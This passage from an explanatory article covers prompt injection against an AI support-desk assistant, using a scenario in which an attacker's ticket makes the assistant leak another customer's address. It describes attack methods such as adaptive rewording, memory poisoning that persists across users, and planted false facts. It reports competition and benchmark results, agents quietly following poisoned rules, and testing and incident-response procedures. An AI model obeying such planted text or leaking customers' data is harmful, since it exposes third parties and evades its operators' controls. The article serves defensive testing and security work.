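Attempts usually aren't independent, and the error can go either way. The formula overstates the danger when some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the 1 per cent is an average over 100 scenarios, and attacks always succeed in one and never in the rest. An attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario then has a 1 per cent chance of success, whether they try once or 100 times. Real results lie between this extreme and full independence. VentureBeat reports that 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6,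 released in February 2026, when it operated a computer by its screen without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 86 per cent of cases after only ten tries. The measured figure was 78.6 per cent after 200 tries, and 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. So at least a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts, while attacks eventually succeeded in the others.

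The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Repeating a failed text may achieve nothing, but Rahman and Kim found that changing the wording can turn an attack that never works into one that always does. Adaptive attacks often succeed against the 12 defences because each attempt improves the next. Max learns something from every reply the assistant sends him, so a shop that explains each refusal in detail helps him improve his attack.

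Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to notice the attack. If the shop blocks an account after three suspicious tickets, Max needs new accounts to continue, and the formula applies only to the attempts he can still make. In the guidance for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker refining a method.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim is affected has an easier task. Anthropic points out that one email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a 1 per cent success rate, an average of ten attempts would succeed, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the victims use the same assistant with the same settings, though, the attempts may tend to succeed or fail together.

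### Asking the user

With user confirmation, the software asks a person to approve a risky action before taking it. The planted text hasn't already misled this person, so they can catch a harmful action if the request shows what will actually happen. The software should therefore build the request from the tool call, showing the real recipient and the full text to be sent, rather than from the model's description, which the planted text may also have influenced.

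People who see many such requests stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it does mean that they get little practice in refusing the occasional bad one. The share of malicious requests that users catch would be more informative.

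Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so a classifier now makes many of the decisions that users used to make. A classifier doesn't get tired, but an attacker can study it and try again, as with the 12 defences. Anthropic says that an attack has to independently defeat the probes, which examine incoming text, and the tool-call classifier, which examines the resulting action. If each misses a tenth of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 100 gets through both. If they miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails and still got through. Anthropic's two layers may be less likely to miss the same attacks because they examine different things, but only testing them against an attack designed to defeat both would show how much this helps.

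To keep approval requests rare at the support desk, software could compare each draft reply with the records the assistant opened and ask Sara only about replies that contain an address from somebody else's record.

### Can a probabilistic defence be enough?

Both sides in this dispute expect models to remain vulnerable to some attacks. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. David C's guidance, published the same month, takes a similar view and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. It adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM. The two sides disagree about whether training, filters and monitoring can make that risk small enough for an agent that reads strangers' text and private data together.

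Developers defend their approach by pointing out that banks and email providers also accept some fraud, watch for it and improve their defences as criminals change methods. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with every attempt, so tests with 200 informed attempts exaggerate the danger. The attack success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark also fell from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1. Preventing an agent from acting on what it reads would certainly make it much less useful, whereas the harm from attacks is uncertain.

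Willison answers that stopping 95 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers look for the other 5 per cent. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but Ben can't make his address secret again. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and the CaMeL and FIDES papers, therefore argue for limits that hold even when the model is fooled. The comparison with fraud also leaves out that the same text may work against every customer of an assistant until the developer notices.

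Willison has the stronger argument on confidentiality where outsiders can easily send text and the data would be worth a determined attacker's time. The shop can easily limit lookups to one customer's record, so it has no reason to rely on a classifier to protect Ben's address. The developers have the stronger argument where the harm is small or reversible, or where any structural limit would make the product unusable. Labels give little protection against false claims in an answer, and a model that follows fewer planted instructions may be the main defence available. OpenAI's practice is closer to Willison's view than readers might expect from the argument. It trains its models to resist, but it also wrote in 2026 that developers should limit the damage from successful attacks, and its link checks and Lockdown Mode do this in ordinary software.

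Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if a company published the full design of its safeguards, paid skilled people to break them for a year, and still reported few broken scenarios after thousands of attempts. A low average success rate per attempt wouldn't be enough. Figures from real use would also help if they counted successful attacks as well as those the filters caught. Developers who trust the layers would have reason to reconsider if criminals stole customers' data through a fully protected product, or if attacks designed for auto mode succeeded as often as those designed for the 12 earlier defences did. The developers' case would also be weaker if CaMeL or FIDES could do most everyday work with few approval requests, because much of that case depends on how many tasks those designs give up.

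## Testing for cross-user effects and responding to a leak

How often Max's ticket would expose Ben's address depends on the shop's own tools, searches and permissions, so the shop has to measure this on its own assistant and can't rely on a supplier's published success rates. The test needs separate accounts for the attacker, the user and the data owner, because a test with one account can't detect a leak from Ben to Max.

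### A paired test with marked data

The shop builds a copy of the support desk with invented customers and the same model version, instructions, tools, filters and memory settings. All outgoing traffic from the copy goes to a server that the shop controls and that only records what arrives. The testers then work through these steps:

1. Create accounts for Max, who can only use the web form, for Sara, with her normal staff permissions, and for Ben, who has a ticket and a customer record.
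2. Put a different unique string, called a marker, in each field of Ben's record. A marker that turns up later shows which field leaked.
3. Write two versions of Max's ticket. Both complain about a late parcel at about the same length, but only one contains the planted text.
4. Restore the copy to its starting state, including its memory, and make Sara's usual request with one version of the ticket. Restore it again and make the same request with the other.
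5. Search everything the assistant wrote, saved or sent for the markers, and compare its answers and actions in the two runs.

The markers should look like ordinary data, such as an invented street name. In one of Rahman and Kim's tests, GPT-4o leaked a token in all ten trials when the planted page labeled it a signature, and in none of 20 when the page labeled it a credential. A model may therefore leak a marker that looks like a password less often than it would leak an address. The test in *Who Remembers What?* (2026) similarly put private facts in ordinary-looking files, such as a half-completed loan application, and then searched other users' memory stores for them.

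Testers who read only the final answer will miss leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) distinguishes seven channels through which data can leak, including tool inputs, shared memory, logs and messages between agents. At the support desk, testers should search for markers in replies, link addresses, saved notes and files, and requests from the browser, the server and the sandbox. They should also check for markers that are encoded or split across several requests. Sara may read Ben's record, so a marker from it is harmless in her summary but is a leak in the reply to Max. If the assistant opens Ben's record when Sara has asked only about Max's ticket, the testers should note that too, even if no data leaks.

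The shop can test its search without running the model. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three invented organisations with 100 documents each. It sends 300 queries in which a user from one organisation asks for another's documents, and counts how often the search returns any of them.

Markers don't reveal a false answer, so testers have to decide beforehand what the right answer is and which record settles it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases this way. In one, a buyer's evidence lists a refund of $1,074.99, but the user has told the agent to go by the order record, which allows $899.99. Some of the planted texts were instructions and others were false statements about rules or facts. A defence that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of texts stating the attacker's goal to 2.4 per cent, but false statements about the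 current situation still worked 12.1 per cent of the time. The shop should therefore test one ticket that tells the assistant to mark Ben's parcel as delivered and another that only states it has arrived.

Ordinary software should score the tests where it can, as in those by Xu and colleagues, because planted text can also sway a model acting as judge. Some leaks, such as a paraphrase of Ben's complaint, require a judgement about meaning, and a person should check a sample of those cases.

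Tests with Sara's test account should also include a conversation, because a single request may understate the risk. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) attacked 14 models with and without a simulated user who kept talking to the agent. With the user, attack success rose from 26.9 to 41.1 per cent overall, and from 5.6 to 24.9 per cent in tasks about leaks of customer records. The two setups differed in several ways, so the conversation alone may not explain the rise.

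### Separating the attack from ordinary errors

An assistant can mix up two customers without any help from an attacker. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, took a public benchmark for retail agents and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. When the lookup tool returned the other customer first, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed the other customer's data in more than nine out of ten. Two of the newest models still changed the wrong account about one time in five. A tester who ran only the attacked version would have blamed the attacker for a faulty lookup. (The remedy was in the lookup too. When it asked for a street address and returned an account only on a match, both harms disappeared and the agents completed as many tasks as before.)

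Results also vary between identical runs, even when the model's temperature is set to zero, which is meant to make it choose the most likely token every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that repeated answers at that setting matched exactly 98.5 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found the same problem in benchmark scores across 60,000 agent runs.

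Rahman and Kim ran one set of attacks on GPT-4o twice, with 160 trials each time, and counted 51 leaks and then 64. The leak rate rose from 31.9 to 40 per cent, or about 8 points. They report a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of leaks. Most of the attack wordings worked nearly always or nearly never, so chance alone would probably not produce an 8-point gap, and something in the service may have changed between the runs. Testers should alternate clean and attacked runs so that such a change affects both equally.

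Suppose the shop tests 100 different sets of tickets, each once with the clean version of Max's ticket and once with the attack:

| | Attacked run leaks | Attacked run doesn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean run leaks** | 3 | 2 |
| **Clean run doesn't leak** | 12 | 83 |

Rahman and Kim's rule would count only the 12 pairs in which the attacked run alone leaked, or 12 per cent. But in two other pairs only the run without the attack leaked, so some of the 12 are probably ordinary variation as well. The better estimate is the difference between the two leak rates, 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

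If the planted text had no effect, each of the 14 pairs that differ would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that 12 or more would leak only in the attacked run is (91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁴, or about 0.6 per cent, so the attack almost certainly had an effect. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that this calculation, McNemar's test, treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't show how much a repeated run would differ. The shop should therefore run each version of each set several times. Because repeated runs of one set don't count as separate sets, it should work out the leak rates for each set before comparing the sets.

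### What a result of zero means

The chance of no success in *n* independent trials is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
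| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean results, the attack's true success rate could still be 1 per cent, which would give Max an even chance of succeeding within 69 tickets.

The bound also applies only to the wordings the shop tested. A tester who ran one of Rahman and Kim's ineffective paraphrases 300 times would report a rate below 1 per cent and miss the ones that always worked. Running 60 wordings five times each is a better use of 300 trials, but even if none of the 60 worked, up to 4.9 per cent of all wordings might work reliably. That figure assumes the 60 are a random sample of what attackers would write, which is not true of any list.

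*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) reports that no private memory became available to the wrong agent in 450 trials. By the formula, the rate is below 0.7 per cent. But the trials were ordinary benchmark tasks in which nobody tried to get at the memories, so the bound doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

Fixed trials, however many, can't replace a person who studies the defences and keeps adjusting the attack, as the tests of published defences showed. After running the fixed list, the shop should give skilled testers an account like Max's, the feedback he would get, and enough time. Microsoft's public challenge gives some idea of how long they would need.

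### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. A participant wrote one email, and a simulated user then made a fixed request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. The participant's email was always in the context at the two easier levels, but a search had to retrieve it at the two harder ones. At the hardest level, the assistant's message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

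The organisers used two models, Phi-3 medium and GPT-4o mini, and five defences: spotlighting, a commercial text classifier, a detector called TaskTracker that reads a model's internal activations, a language model used as a judge, and all four together. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned how far each attempt had got, but couldn't see the assistant's output. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions over two phases from December 2024 to April 2025.

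Fewer than 1 per cent of the first phase's submissions succeeded. Of about 371,000, some 180,000 reached the model without being detected, 7,200 of those made it call the email tool, and 3,000 got both the address and the content right. The picture is much worse when the count is of teams instead of submissions. The table shows the share of teams that eventually beat each defence at the hardest level with GPT-4o mini:

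| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| Model as judge | 32% |
| All of them | 17% |

Across all levels, successful teams had made an average of 89 failed submissions against the text classifier and 506 against the judge. A company that stops testing after 50 attempts would miss many attacks that a patient attacker would find.

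In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers had strengthened several defences at once and used only the two easier levels, and fewer teams took part. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks unchanged on later models, the attacks still succeeded 47 per cent of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 per cent against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Meta SecAlign failed 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent on earlier benchmarks.

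A more recent competition also covered coding and computer use, and required attackers to hide what they had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successes in over 271,000 attempts by 464 participants. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across 13 models.

### What public benchmarks leave out

LLMail-Inject doesn't test whether an attack on one user can affect another. The stolen forecast was in the user's own mailbox, and the assistant kept no memory that another person's session could read. AgentDojo also centres on one user's accounts. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reviewed 25 benchmark papers and found that 14 covered tool responses, one covered persistent memory, and none covered messages between agents.

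Several benchmarks from 2026 fill part of the gap:

| Benchmark | Attacker | Data of several people | State that outlasts or crosses sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiSAs | No | Yes | Yes, memory shared by a team |
| WeClawArena | Yes | Yes | Separate workspaces, linked by messages |
| MemHarmBench | Yes | Harm to others counts | Yes, one agent's memory |

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests the arrangement closest to the shop's. In its 265 scenarios, a team shares one system of agents, and each fact is labelled with the people who may see it. Even the best models didn't reliably restrict each fact to those people, and adding memory increased leaks between users. But everyone in the scenarios cooperates, so the benchmark doesn't measure what Max could do on purpose.

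*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does include attackers. Each of its 124 tasks, such as a purchase that needs a buyer, a seller and an approver, has a harmless version and four attacked ones, much like the paired test. However, each person has their own agent and private workspace, whereas Sara's assistant reads both customers' data.

In Wang, Feng and colleagues' (2026) *MemHarmBench*, the attack enters an agent's memory in one session and the testers remove the original text before the next. The 12 attack goals include spreading to other users. Once a planted rule was in memory, the agents followed it in 59 to 76 per cent of later tasks. Those rates exclude cases where the rule wasn't saved, and saving was more likely because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention. More usefully for testers, in about 56 per cent of the later tasks the agent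 followed the attacker's rule, completed the job and showed no odd behaviour. MemoryDojo, from Yang and colleagues, also tracks poisoned content through a single agent's memory.

None of these benchmarks combines an attacker, another person's data and memory shared between users. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) identifies a related gap: a system can pass separate tests of its database, memory and resistance to injection but still leak a value by reading it from the database, saving it in memory and later passing it to another agent.

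The shop can test its own case by running the paired test across two sessions. In the first, Sara's account processes either the clean or the attacked version of Max's ticket, and the testers then delete the ticket but keep the memory. In the second, Tom's account asks the assistant to answer Ben. The testers record separately whether the planted text was in memory and whether it changed the answer to Ben, because each problem needs a different fix.

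### The first hours after a suspected leak

Suppose a shop employee notices that a reply to Max contains Ben's address. The shop doesn't yet know whether Max planned the leak, how many other customers it affects, or whether the assistant is still leaking data.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the contexts, tool calls and network logs, and suspend automatic deletion. The copies must keep hidden characters, because the planted text may consist of them.
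2. **Disable the exits.** Turn off replies, links, outgoing requests and scheduled tasks, and stop the assistant from saving new memories. If data are still leaving, do this first, provided that it doesn't erase the logs. Staff can answer tickets by hand in the meantime.
3. **Trace the source text.** Find the context that produced the reply and list every piece an outsider could have written. Rerun the request in the test copy with one piece removed at a time. If the leak stops only when Max's ticket is missing, the ticket is the likely cause, subject to the same repeated runs as before.
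4. **Find every session that retrieved it.** Search by the ticket's identifier, and by the identifiers of notes and summaries made from it, since the wording may have changed. Include sessions in which nothing looked wrong.
5. **Purge what remains.** Remove the ticket from the search index, along with stored memories and summaries that came from it.
6. **Replace exposed credentials.** Revoke any key or password that was in an affected context without waiting for proof that it left. For keys kept in a vault, check what the assistant did with them.
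7. **Establish whose data were involved.** Separate the people whose data the assistant sent out from those whose data it only read, and from those whose records it could have opened but didn't.

Investigators who use a language model to read the logs should give it no tools, because the logs contain the attack. They should also look for false answers. If Max's text closed Ben's complaint, someone has to reopen it.

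Purging poisoned content is difficult because it can survive in other places, including the caches, saved skills, permissions and shared files listed in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026).

The assistant can't be relied on to repair its own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned agents' memories and then gave every agent the same neutral clean-up prompt. Only 56.1 per cent of the poisoned cases ended with the bad content gone and all the required good memories intact. Removing entries according to their recorded source works better than looking for suspicious wording. In tests described in *memorywire* (2026), it was the best of seven procedures, with a recovery score of 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. No automatic procedure worked when the bad instruction was inside an otherwise accurate note from a trusted source, so a person has to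 review those notes. Before turning the exits back on, the shop should rerun the paired test with Max's actual ticket.

### Who must be told

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. A false delivery status in Ben's record can therefore count as a breach even if nothing leaked.

Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data, here the shop, to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. Notification isn't required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under European Data Protection Board guidance, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The shop probably reaches that point on Tuesday morning, when it confirms that the reply went to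 Max. It can't delay notification until it understands the attack, but it can send the details in stages. A supplier that handles the data on the shop's behalf must tell the shop without undue delay.

Under Article 34, the shop must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. The shop may not know whether a stranger who has Ben's address is a danger to him, so it should tell him even if the law might not require it. The shop must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

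The United Kingdom has the same 72-hour rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches, so an operator should check which version is in force. In the United States, duties differ between states and industries, and many state laws apply only to particular kinds of data, such as Social Security or bank account numbers.

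### Records that must exist beforehand

Nobody can reconstruct a context after the event if the application didn't save it, because the search results, memory and tickets will have changed.

| Record | What it lets the shop find out |
|---|---|
| Full context of each call, with model and prompt versions | What the model read |
| Identifiers of retrieved tickets, records and notes | Which other sessions read the same text |
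| Tool calls, their results and any approvals | What the assistant opened, changed or sent |
| Outgoing requests from the browser, server and sandbox | Whether data left, and where they went |
| The source of each memory and everything made from it | What to purge |
| Which credentials each connector uses | What to replace |

For the memory entries, *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a workable minimum of four fields: the agent that created the entry, the protocol it came through, the agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes. A shop would also need to record the ticket and customer account behind each entry, since the same agent writes notes for every customer.

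If Sara's account can open 40,000 customer records and no log shows which ones the assistant read, the shop may have to treat all 40,000 customers as possibly affected.

The logs are also a privacy risk. A full record of contexts contains a second copy of Ben's address, phone number and complaint, along with the same kinds of data about every other customer the assistant has helped. An attacker who gains access to the logs can read all of it without using prompt injection. The GDPR also forbids the shop from keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the possibility of an incident doesn't justify keeping everything indefinitely.

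A reasonable compromise is to keep full contexts for perhaps 30 days, in encrypted storage that neither the assistant nor ordinary staff can open, and to keep the identifiers and tool names for a year or more. If the shop discovers an attack late, the full contexts may already be deleted. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak after it was reported, so a customer who kept contexts for 30 days could not have checked the start of that period once the fix arrived. The identifiers would still show which sessions had retrieved a suspicious email, though not always what the assistant had done with it.
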